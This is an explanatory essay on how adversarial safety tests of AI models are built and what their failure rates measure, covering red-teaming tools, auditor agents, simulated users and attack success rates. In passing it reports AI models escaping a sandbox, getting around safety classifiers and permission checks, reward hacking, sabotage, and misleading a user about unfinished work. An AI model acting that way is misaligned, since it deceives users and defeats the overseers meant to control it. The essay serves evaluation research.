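# Adversarially constructed evaluations of AI models and what their failure rates measure

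## Failure rates from tests built to make models fail

AI developers test their models for safety before releasing them, often on cases that the testers wrote or picked because they expected the model to fail. The result is usually a percentage. A typical example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.827 on challenging prompts about hate, so about 17% of its answers counted as breaking OpenAI's content policy. Just above the scores, OpenAI warns that such error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning what people ordinarily send to ChatGPT.

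The 17% is the share of bad answers the model gave on a test set that OpenAI built around difficult conversations from real use, which its existing models had not yet handled well. OpenAI also ran the model without the system-level safeguards that surround it in the product. The figure therefore does not mean that one in six ChatGPT answers is hateful, or even one in six on sensitive subjects.

### What the rate averages over

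The same prompt, sent twice to a language model, may get a refusal and then a harmful reply. The model writes one word or word fragment at a time, computing a probability for each possible next one, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different word early on can change the rest of the answer. A model therefore fails on a given prompt with some probability.

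Write $p(x)$ for the chance that the target model (the model under test) fails on prompt $x$. A test with $n$ prompts and one answer to each then estimates

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i).$$

The deployment rate, which is how often the failure occurs across the model's actual use after release, is also an average, but in it each prompt counts as often as people send it. If $w(x)$ is the share of use that prompt $x$ makes up, the deployment rate is

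$$\sum_x w(x)\,p(x).$$

The model's chances of failing are the same in both formulas, and only the weights differ. Suppose a model fails half the time on one kind of request, which makes up one in 10,000 deployment requests, and never fails on anything else. Its failure rate is 50% on a test consisting only of such requests and 0.005% in deployment. Both rates are correct, but they have different estimands, meaning the exact quantities they estimate.

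Testers who draw conversations at random from real use get a representative sample, so the average failure rate should be close to the rate in deployment. Testers who pick hard cases deliberately ignore how often each kind of request occurs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for the reasoning model released shortly before GPT-5.5 Instant, reports both kinds of result. On challenging prompts about harassment, the model scored 0.822, a failure rate of about 18%. OpenAI also took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and estimated that 0.056% of conversation turns would break the harassment policy. The rate on the hard prompts is more than 300 times higher. OpenAI calls the traffic estimate experimental and says such estimates can have significant biases, but even if it were ten times too low, the rate on the hard prompts would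 still be more than 30 times higher.

Both figures also depend on a judge, the model or person that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. OpenAI uses other language models as judges for these tests. In the GPT-5.5 card, the score on hate fell to 0.868 from the previous model's 0.943, and OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. A failure rate is therefore the share of counted units (here, answers) that the judge marks as failures.

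Chance also adds error. The table below compares failure rates, calculated from the scores, for GPT-5.5 Instant and the model it replaced, GPT-5.3 Instant.

| Category of challenging prompt | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 7.5% | 6.6% | no |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 7.3% | 4.3% | no |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 5.7% | no |
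| Hate (including harassment) | 9.6% | 17.3% | no |
| Self-harm | 11.6% | 12.2% | no |
| Gore | 13.3% | 29.7% | yes |
| Sexual content | 14.3% | 19.4% | yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 15.5% | 19.0% | no |

The failure rate on hate nearly doubled, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. It used an exact McNemar test, which excludes prompts on which both models got the same verdict. The test then checks whether the remaining failures are split between the old and new models more unevenly than chance would likely produce.

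The extremism row suggests how few prompts may be behind such a figure. The old model never failed there, so every failure of the new one counts against it, and six failures to none would be significant at the usual 5% threshold ($2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 0.03$). If OpenAI used that threshold and one answer per prompt, GPT-5.5 Instant failed on at most five extremism prompts. At a failure rate of 5.7%, five failures imply a set of about 88 prompts, and fewer failures imply a smaller set. The hate set may well be larger, but it would be unwise to rely on the third decimal of 0.827.

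### Why testers choose hard cases

Hard sets are unlike ordinary use, but sampling ordinary use instead is not enough, partly because easy tests become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an older, standard set of requests for forbidden content on which recent models were close to perfect. When every version scores near 100%, the scores no longer show which version is better. OpenAI announced that it would stop publishing results from that set and use a harder one, which later yielded the 17% figure.

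Hard tests also become too easy as models improve. One of OpenAI's tests measures resistance to prompt injection by hiding malicious instructions in the data that a model fetches from connected services. GPT-5.1 Thinking withstood 65% of these attacks, and GPT-5.2 Thinking withstood 97%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had a score of 1.000, and in September OpenAI retired the test as saturated.

The other reason is that serious failures are rare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the harassment policy. At that rate, someone who read 10,000 random turns would have about a 42% chance of finding no violations. They would need to read roughly 35,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and many more to learn what triggers the violations. Some failures that developers worry about are much rarer than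 harassment. OpenAI says in the GPT-5 card that emotional dependency and mental distress are hard to measure partly because they matter a great deal yet seem to occur rarely. A set of hard cases collects such failures so that people can study them, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

### From human testers to AI ones

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red teaming, the practice of searching for bad cases by hand, to simulations that the US military ran in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. *STAR* (2024) explains that red teaming of AI is adversarial because the tester intends to bring out undesirable behaviour, which distinguishes it from innocuous use.

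Human testers are expensive and can think of only so many cases, so Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had a language model write the test questions. They put the questions to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and used a classifier trained to spot offensive content to sort the replies. They tried several ways of producing the questions, from simply asking a model for them to training it by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding it for success. The method found tens of thousands of offensive replies, but that count depends on how many questions the attacking model writes and does not by itself measure how offensive the chatbot is.

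Later in 2022, Anthropic released 38,961 human-written attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack successfully as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while the other types Anthropic tested showed no such trend.

By 2026 the automated version had become routine at the large developers. The GPT-5.5 Instant card includes tests in which an AI model plays the user and keeps up a long, difficult conversation on a topic such as self-harm. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its own refusals). It also trained a dedicated attacker, GPT-Red, which improves by practising against other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses attacks written by GPT-Red and similar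 models, as well as attackers that adapt their strategy to the target's replies. The results are given either as attack success rates or as the share of attacks that the model withstood.

Many of the newer tests concern agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An auditor, an AI model that plays the users, the tools and the surroundings, can put an agent under pressure for a whole working session, and a judge then reads the finished run. Anthropic's "automated behavioral audit" is a test of this kind, and the company used it again for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how much the model's behavior changed because it recognized it was being tested.

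### Three uses of a failure rate

People use these failure rates in at least three ways, each of which needs different evidence: to prove that a behaviour can occur, to compare models, and to predict what a model will do in ordinary use.

One observed case is enough to prove that a model can do something, no matter how contrived the test was or how many trials were run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity, but it still shows that the model can do this. A test that finds no failures proves much less. In a note added to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

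Anthropic reports that, on its behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. The absolute level hardly matters for a comparison like this, but the models must have faced equivalent scenarios and the same judge, and the gap must be larger than chance would produce. The 17% does not meet that last condition, since OpenAI could not distinguish it from GPT-5.3 Instant's 10%.

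Comparing scores across documents is riskier still. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on the prompt-injection test in its own card in April and 1.000 on the test of the same name in the GPT-5.6 card in July. OpenAI says in general terms that it retests older models in their latest versions and that results vary somewhat. Scores also depend on which models the attacks were aimed at. The fixed set of jailbreaks in the GPT-6 Astra card came from attackers instructed to break past GPT models, and OpenAI says those models' lower scores are to be expected. Some of Astra's lead on that set therefore comes from how the attacks were collected.

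Predicting the deployment failure rate requires the weights $w(x)$, which a hard test set does not contain. One crude remedy is to divide the test result by a constant. The GPT-5.5 Instant card divides by ten for a test of gender stereotypes, which has over 600 prompts that OpenAI chose to be ten times harder than ordinary traffic, and reports 0.0101. But OpenAI picked those prompts because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, gave biased answers to them, and there is no reason to expect a newer model to be exactly ten times worse on them than in ordinary use. In the GPT-5.5 card, the corresponding factor for harassment was over 300. Treating the undivided figure as an upper bound on the deployment rate is no safer, because ordinary use may contain failures that nobody thought to put in the test.

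Monitoring actual use is a more direct way to measure failure rates. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 at work inside the company and found it getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure is a share of actual use, but it leaves out whatever the monitoring missed, and work inside an AI company may not resemble what customers do. It also comes from a model already in use, whereas a forecast, such as the 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, is made before release and can be checked afterward.

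Some readers would give up the hard tests for more numbers of this kind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, welcomes the attention to production traffic in *GPT-5.6*, his commentary on that model's system card. He does not much care whether a determined user can extract hateful statements, so long as hateful output is rare in practice. That seems right for hateful text, because the harm grows roughly with the amount of it. It seems much less right for help with a biological weapon, where one success may be all an attacker needs and where the attacker, like the tester, looks for the prompts on which the model is weakest.

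## How one AI system is set to pressure another

Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three language models in each test: an auditor, a target and a judge. The researcher supplies a seed, which is a short written instruction to the auditor on what scenario to create and what behaviour to look for. Anthropic tried the tool on 14 models with 111 seeds, covering behaviours such as deceiving users, flattering them and resisting shutdown. Writing the emails, documents and software for these scenarios by hand would have taken far longer.

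Following one built-in seed, the auditor plays a user near the start of a manic episode and tests whether the target will support the user's destructive plans. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, part of the tool's documentation, gives the seed in full, including the advice to use rollback "liberally when it declines or is lukewarm". Rollback means returning to an earlier point in the conversation and trying something else. The person who writes the seed decides much of the pressure, and the auditor works out the rest during the conversation.

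### An audit from seed to score

Take an invented example, milder than most of Petri's own seeds:

> The target is an assistant at a town library. A librarian asks it to check forty book records, but the catalogue stops responding after twenty-five. See whether the target reports the whole job as done. If it is honest, go back and try a librarian in more of a hurry.

The auditor first makes a plan, which the target never sees. It then writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the first user message. In this example, the target's role is to work for Elmford Library and check records on request. The auditor also declares a tool for looking up a book by its number. The tool has no catalogue behind it and runs no real code, so the auditor makes up the result whenever the target calls it. Finally, the auditor writes an opening message from a librarian,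 Ruth, who wants all forty records compared with the shelf list.

The target requests the first records, and the auditor returns plausible titles and shelf marks. After the twenty-fifth record, the auditor returns a time-out error. The target tries again, gets the same error, and reports to Ruth that it has checked twenty-five records and could not reach the other fifteen. That is the right answer, and a simpler test would end there with a pass.

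In Petri the auditor can roll back to the start, which erases the conversation for the target while the auditor keeps its own record of it. This time Ruth adds that her board meeting starts in two minutes and she needs one line. The target hits the same error and replies that the records match. When Ruth asks whether that includes the last fifteen, it admits that it does not. The auditor then ends the conversation, which would otherwise have stopped at a preset limit on turns.

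The judge reads the whole transcript, with the messages numbered and the branches marked. For each dimension, such as deception or flattery, it gives a score from 1 to 10 and a written justification that cites particular messages. It might give this target a 5 for deceiving the user, since the target misled Ruth but corrected itself when she asked. It might give a 1 for evaluation awareness, because nothing in the transcript suggests that the target suspected a test. The judge also scores whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop, and how realistic the setup looks. Meridian Labs advises users to check the audit's scores before trusting the target's.

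It is unclear what the 5 measures. The target misled a hurried librarian, but the auditor tried that approach only because the target had been honest with a patient one. Suppose a target has an independent 10% chance of failing on each approach, and the judge marks the run as a failure if any branch contains one. The failure rate is then 10% with one approach and $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%, with five, although the target hasn't changed. A real auditor also learns from each abandoned branch, so its later attempts may well work better than its first.

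### Later versions of Petri

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. It also added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. Anthropic ran every seed with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and had three models score each transcript. Each target therefore has 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores, though the three scores for each transcript come from a single test.

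With the third version, Anthropic split the auditor and target into components that testers can change separately. It also handed development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral. The current version, which Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents, runs on the Inspect evaluation framework and comes with over 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions. By default, an audit lasts up to 30 turns, with rollback on and the realism filter off. Users can change all of this, so two organisations that both report Petri scores may have run quite different tests.

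*Petri Dish*, an add-on from Meridian Labs, gives the auditor less freedom. It runs the target inside real coding-agent software, such as Claude Code, which sets the system prompt and the tools.

### How seed wording moves the score

In one of Anthropic's launch experiments, on whistleblowing, the auditor placed the target as an agent in a fictional company, gave it a routine job such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. The researchers then changed one element at a time. In the original version, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest whistleblowing score, about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 had the lowest, about 0.25. GPT-5's score fell below 0.05 when the scenario no longer gave the model freedom to act on its own. Some models tried to report the company even when its supposed offence, putting sugar in candy, was harmless.

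Small changes in how a scenario is staged can also affect scores. For version 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seeds so that opportunities for misbehaviour came later and were surrounded by more mundane material. Several targets then scored lower on unprompted initiative, meaning drastic actions that nobody requested. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was probably because some targets had missed or ignored the opportunities. A model that overlooks an opportunity gets the same low score as one that notices it and chooses not to act.

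Anthropic says that Petri's scores are mainly meaningful relative to one another. Their absolute level depends on how many of the seeds could plausibly bring out a given behaviour, a number Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". The choice of seeds affects the scores as the weights $w(x)$ affect a deployment rate, but nobody has tried to match the seeds to actual use. Adding twenty seeds about flattery would change every model's average for flattery, but might not change how the models rank.

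### Bloom: many scenarios for one behaviour

Petri is meant for exploring. In December 2025, Anthropic released a companion tool, *Bloom*, to measure a single behaviour (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). The researcher describes the behaviour, and a model works out what it involves and drafts scenarios, each with a simulated user, a system prompt and an environment. The auditor then plays out each scenario without rollback, improvising the user's messages and the tool results, and a judge scores each run from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score 7 or more, which is a failure rate in the ordinary sense. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the Inspect version, turns a description into seeds and a scoring guide for Petri's auditor and judge.

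Bloom keeps the description and the settings fixed, but the scenarios may differ between runs. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask people to cite the full configuration with any result. They also repeated 50 scenarios five times each. Scores were stable for scenarios that nearly always or nearly never brought out the behaviour, and varied a lot for those in between. Chance alone would produce this pattern, because a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half.

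More turns can raise or lower the failure rate. A Bloom run continues until the auditor has elicited the behaviour or reached the turn limit, so a higher limit gives the auditor more chances to elicit it. But the rate of self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour its own work when it should judge neutrally, tended to fall after the first turn. The extra turns gave the target a chance to take back its biased answer.

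Gupta and colleagues also checked whether such settings change the ranking of four Claude models on this bias. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 for conversation length and only 0.38 for the auditor's reasoning effort. With four models, 0.38 is hard to distinguish from chance ($p = 0.21$). Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three depended considerably on how much reasoning the auditor did.

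### Simulated users

A simulated user is an auditor that writes only the human side of a conversation. OpenAI uses simulated users in its tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Older versions of these tests gave the target a fixed dialogue and scored its last reply. In the newer ones, each user message responds to what the target has just written, so the same starting point can lead to different conversations. OpenAI sets the subject and makes the user adversarial, and the simulator chooses the words and the direction. GPT-5.5 Instant complied with policy in 91.3% of its messages in the self-harm conversations, 96.3% in those on emotional reliance and 99.9% in those on mental health. The share of whole conversations without a violation could be lower.

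In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 simulated users by combining five psychiatric vulnerabilities, including depression, mania and psychosis, with six intentions, such as seeking reassurance or permission to do something risky. Petri's auditor played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The rate of concerning replies rose as the conversations went on, and it rose fastest with the manic and psychotic users, so a two-turn test would have missed much of the increase.

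Here the researchers, several of them psychiatrists, chose the pressure when they wrote the 30 characters. Their choices affect the averages because characters with obsessive-compulsive disorder drew the least concerning replies and those with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning. Each character counts equally, regardless of how common such people are among real users.

Simulated users also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from *τ-bench*, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. The simulators were more uniform and more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when things went wrong. Telling simulators to be difficult presumably makes them somewhat less cooperative, but it might just as easily make them all difficult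 in the same way.

### Attackers that learn what works

A Petri auditor looks for a kind of behaviour and may find something nobody expected. An optimised attacker instead receives a specific goal, such as making an agent leak private data, and improves its attempts based on how close they come to achieving it.

OpenAI's GPT-Red learned to pressure other models through self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defending models train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting and finishing their original task (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new approaches. OpenAI fixes the goal and the place where the attacker may insert text, typically one tool result or a few unimportant files. An attempt that breaks the rules earns nothing.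 Within those limits, the attacker chooses how to apply pressure, using whatever succeeded in training.

The attacker can also practise on the target before it submits a final attempt. Wallace and colleagues measured how much this helps, using an attacker with no special training. They counted a test case as a success if at least one attempt worked, and the attack success rate rose with the number of attempts. With the same number of attempts, an attacker that could read each response and revise did better than one that made independent attempts. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the number of attempts is known.

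In audits for a named behaviour, the score also depends on how the auditor searches. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, tested one small open model on a fixed set of 100 Bloom scenarios. The average judge score was 23.5% with one run per scenario, 51% with the best results from eight runs per scenario, and 66% when the auditor could also learn from earlier rounds.

OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test for GPT-5.5 Instant measures how well the model holds up in the worst case, and OpenAI expects the result to vary more as the attacker's budget grows. With a very large budget, both the target and the judge have to handle every scenario, so a mistake by the judge can look like a successful attack.

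An attacker's strength also depends on the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) models attack success as a function of the gap between the attacker's and target's scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. If that relationship holds, a developer that keeps the same attacker for years will see the attacker's success rate fall as targets become more capable, even if they are no safer in other respects.

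The strongest auditor isn't necessarily the best one for comparing models. The *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, a small auditing package, warns that an auditor that is too strong pushes even safe models to the bottom of the scale, so the scores no longer show differences between models.

### The same target with a different auditor

The most direct evidence on the choice of auditor comes from an October 2026 experiment with Petri. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audit two targets, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5 itself. One behaviour they tested for was reward hacking, defined here as using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Some auditors received only Petri's usual instructions and a description of the behaviour. Others also received a real codebase for inspiration, or transcripts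 of the target's performance on a related benchmark. The table gives the average score from three judges on the scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more reward hacking. Each average covers 20 runs, except one, which covers 18.

| Target | Auditor | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
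| Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

An evaluator who used only GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, with no extra material, would have concluded that neither target does much reward hacking. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor and access to the transcripts, they would have found it a serious problem in both.

The transcripts contributed less to the increase than the table suggests. Slater and colleagues had included the benchmark's abstract to explain them, and most of the increase remained when they supplied the abstract alone. One paragraph about how another test works was apparently enough to give the auditor better ideas. The increase disappeared when the researchers switched to another team's seeds, which described reward hacking differently.

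The codebase lowered scores in three of the four pairs with those other seeds. It may have tied the auditor to a less promising scenario, or the added realism may have changed how the target behaved. The seeds came from *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), in which Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger found no significant change in reward hacking when they gave auditors similar material. When Slater and colleagues rescored their runs with that team's yes-or-no grading, the effect was no longer significant, probably because a two-point scale hides smaller shifts.

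These results don't support a general ranking of auditors. Sycophancy here meant backing a bad code change under pressure from the user. As the auditor, Grok 4.5 elicited higher sycophancy scores than GPT-5.6 Sol did from DeepSeek (7.4 against 5.7), but lower scores when the target was Grok 4.5 (2.4 against 3.4). With 20 runs each, the uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases.

An audit can also fail because of a problem with the auditor. In the tests of harmful compliance, safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol as a possible cybersecurity risk unless it had the codebase, and the researchers left the blocked pairs out of their analysis. In one sycophancy run, Grok 4.5 wrote its tool commands as plain text, so no audit took place, but the target still received the lowest possible score, which looks like good behaviour. Slater and colleagues recommend piloting a study with several auditors.

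Bloom's results also depend on which model acts as auditor. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 write scenarios for models with known quirks, then used four different models as auditors. One quirk was to become more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. With GPT-5 as auditor, the quirky model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one, compared with about six points higher with the other auditors. The researchers had put the quirk into the system prompt, so it was certainly there.

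The choice of simulator also affects results when the simulator plays an ordinary user, a role that leaves it less to invent. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports average scores from 0.644 to 0.796 for the same GPT-5.5 agent, depending on which simulator played the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the user changed a GPT-4o agent's success rate by nearly nine percentage points. Both papers measure whether the agent completed its task. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) instead measures how often an agent breaks a rule by changing records without authorisation. Two models did this often enough for written guidance to bring a large improvement, but only one of the improvements remained when both models faced the same simulator. The paper recommends naming the simulator next to any such rate and keeping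 it the same in comparisons. OpenAI's description of its mental-health tests doesn't name the model that plays the user.

Other experiments found that changing the auditor or simulated user had almost no effect. Skapars and Manino replaced their local auditor with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and judged the two interchangeable. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent's scores had a standard deviation of only about two percentage points across simulators. The results may differ because some auditors have more to decide. The simulated users in *AppWorld-UL* mostly answer an agent's questions from information they already have, whereas a Petri auditor with a one-paragraph seed has to invent a whole workplace. That wouldn't explain Skapars and Manino's result, since their auditor had plenty of freedom, but their target was a small model that may have given way to almost any auditor.

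Agreement between auditors does not prove their quality. On one set of tasks in *UserProxyBench*, the agent had the same success rate, 0.947, with two different simulators, although the simulators scored 0.474 and 0.737 on how well they imitated a user.

### Testing the auditors

Researchers can test an auditor by planting behaviours in a model and checking whether the auditor finds them. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a red-teaming agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. Researchers had implanted ten unusual behaviours in test models, and the agent, which was not told what to look for, uncovered seven. It needed a person to go through the many transcripts of possible problems it produced.

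Ten behaviours are too few to estimate precisely how often such behaviours would be found. If each were equally likely to be found, finding seven would be compatible with a probability anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Anthropic also cautions that implanted behaviours may not resemble the ones that models acquire by themselves. The implanted ones could be easier to find, because somebody designed each as a distinct habit.

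A different agent in the same project built tests for behaviours that the researchers named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished a model with the implanted behaviour from one without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent investigated a model with a hidden goal by talking to it and using tools to examine its internals. It identified the goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and in 42% when Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings.

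A later exercise also checked for false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human working with an auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did, so the result doesn't extend to a model that conceals its aims.

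Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten quirks, and the quirky model scored clearly higher than the ordinary model on nine. On the tenth, self-promotion, they read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one instructed to do so, so Bloom's finding of no difference was correct. The researchers could work this out because they knew which behaviours they had implanted, but they generally don't know how common a behaviour is in an unmodified model. Tests with implanted behaviours can therefore show that a failure rate rises when the behaviour is present, but not that a rate of 30% is correct.

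## What the percentage counts

A failure rate of 30% can be right or wrong only as an estimate of a particular quantity, and testers often don't state which quantity they mean. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a medical trial to explain the problem. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors use these percentages to estimate how future patients would fare on each treatment. If the researchers had counted survivors after two years for the new treatment and after three for the standard one, the comparison would be invalid, no matter how many patients took part.

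A sensible medical study would avoid that mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues found close equivalents in well-known papers on jailbreaks, where they are easier to miss because both numbers are called "attack success rate".

### Criteria, goals and conditions

In this framework, three things define the quantity being estimated. The success criteria determine which outputs count as failures. The distribution of goals describes what attackers might ask for and how often they ask for each. The conditions include what the attacker knows and may do, and how the target is set up. In the notation used earlier, the distribution of goals gives the weights $w(x)$, while the criteria and conditions determine the chance of failure $p(x)$.

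Two rates are comparable if they are meant to estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. A precise definition of what to count isn't enough, because testers could count every reply that contains the word "hibiscus", to use the paper's example, and learn nothing about safety.

Changing the grading criteria can change a failure rate even when the model stays the same. For the system card of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic replaced its influence operations test, and its graders now count partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful. A model that writes half a propaganda campaign and then stops could pass under a more lenient rule.

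A less obvious problem is that a prompt labeled harmful may not ask for anything harmful. Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, wrote 160 "harmful" prompts based on the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Between 31% and 52% of the prompts succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model. One prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which those policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading. Chu and colleagues also reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the political activities category. Chouldechova and colleagues checked its ten prompts against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not in two. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something rather than asking it to do it.

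Failure rates for different kinds of harm are also hard to compare. GPT-5.5 Instant failed on 29.7% of OpenAI's challenging prompts about gore and on 6.6% of those about violent crime. This could mean that the model is worse at handling gore or that the gore prompts are harder. Nobody has put the two sets on a common scale of difficulty. If OpenAI had drawn both from ordinary traffic, the comparison would at least show which kind of request the model handles worse in practice.

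Changing the attacker can even reverse the ranking of two models. Anthropic tests its coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, which hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In the September 2026 results, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Claude Opus 5, so Opus 5 looked safer. Gray Swan then built a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, the new version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5.

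Both versions of the attacker had trained on the test scenarios. Anthropic calls this setup deliberately permissive, since a real attacker seldom gets to practise on the exact system they want to break into. The success rates therefore estimate how often an attacker with that practice succeeds, and one that had never seen the scenarios would presumably do worse.

Those figures for Fable 5.1 also largely measure a different model. When a safety classifier flags a request as a possible cyberattack, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the test with the weaker attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attack succeeded. The rate that includes both models is the useful one for customers, because they get the substitute too. Customers may also have extra detectors that scan for injected instructions, which lowered the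 rate to 2.05%. Researchers learn little from the 9.26% about how well Fable 5.1 itself resists such attacks. The zero in 369 isn't a fair measure either, because it covers only the requests that the classifier let through.

Testers are sometimes wrong about the test conditions. Gray Swan discovered that runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had let the newer Claude models reason before answering, because a default setting had changed without the testers noticing.

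### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts is the condition that most often makes two attack success rates incomparable. Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and 98% in 392.

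In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues attacked Llama 2, an open model that Meta released that year. They left the harmful prompt unchanged and varied the settings that control how the software picks each next word. They tried 49 settings and drew eight replies with each, for a total of 392 replies per prompt. They used a scoring model to pick the most harmful-looking reply, and a judge decided whether it counted as a success. They reported success on 89% of prompts, against 31% for an established attack called GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

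GCG adds a string of characters to the prompt and improves the string over 500 steps. Huang and colleagues sampled only one reply with the final string, so they compared the best of 392 tries with a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to the mismatched survival rates. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries, for example by using the strings from its intermediate steps. GCG might still have done worse, but the published numbers don't show whether it would have.

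Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, generating 49 replies to each of 100 prompts under each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% under almost every setting. Raising the temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often, increased the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies.

These two results are compatible because a higher temperature made success less likely on many prompts but slightly more likely on others where it had been practically impossible. A prompt that rises from 0% to 2% barely changes the average for single replies, but over 49 replies its chance of at least one success rises from zero to 63%. The settings mattered mainly because Huang and colleagues combined them with a very large number of tries.

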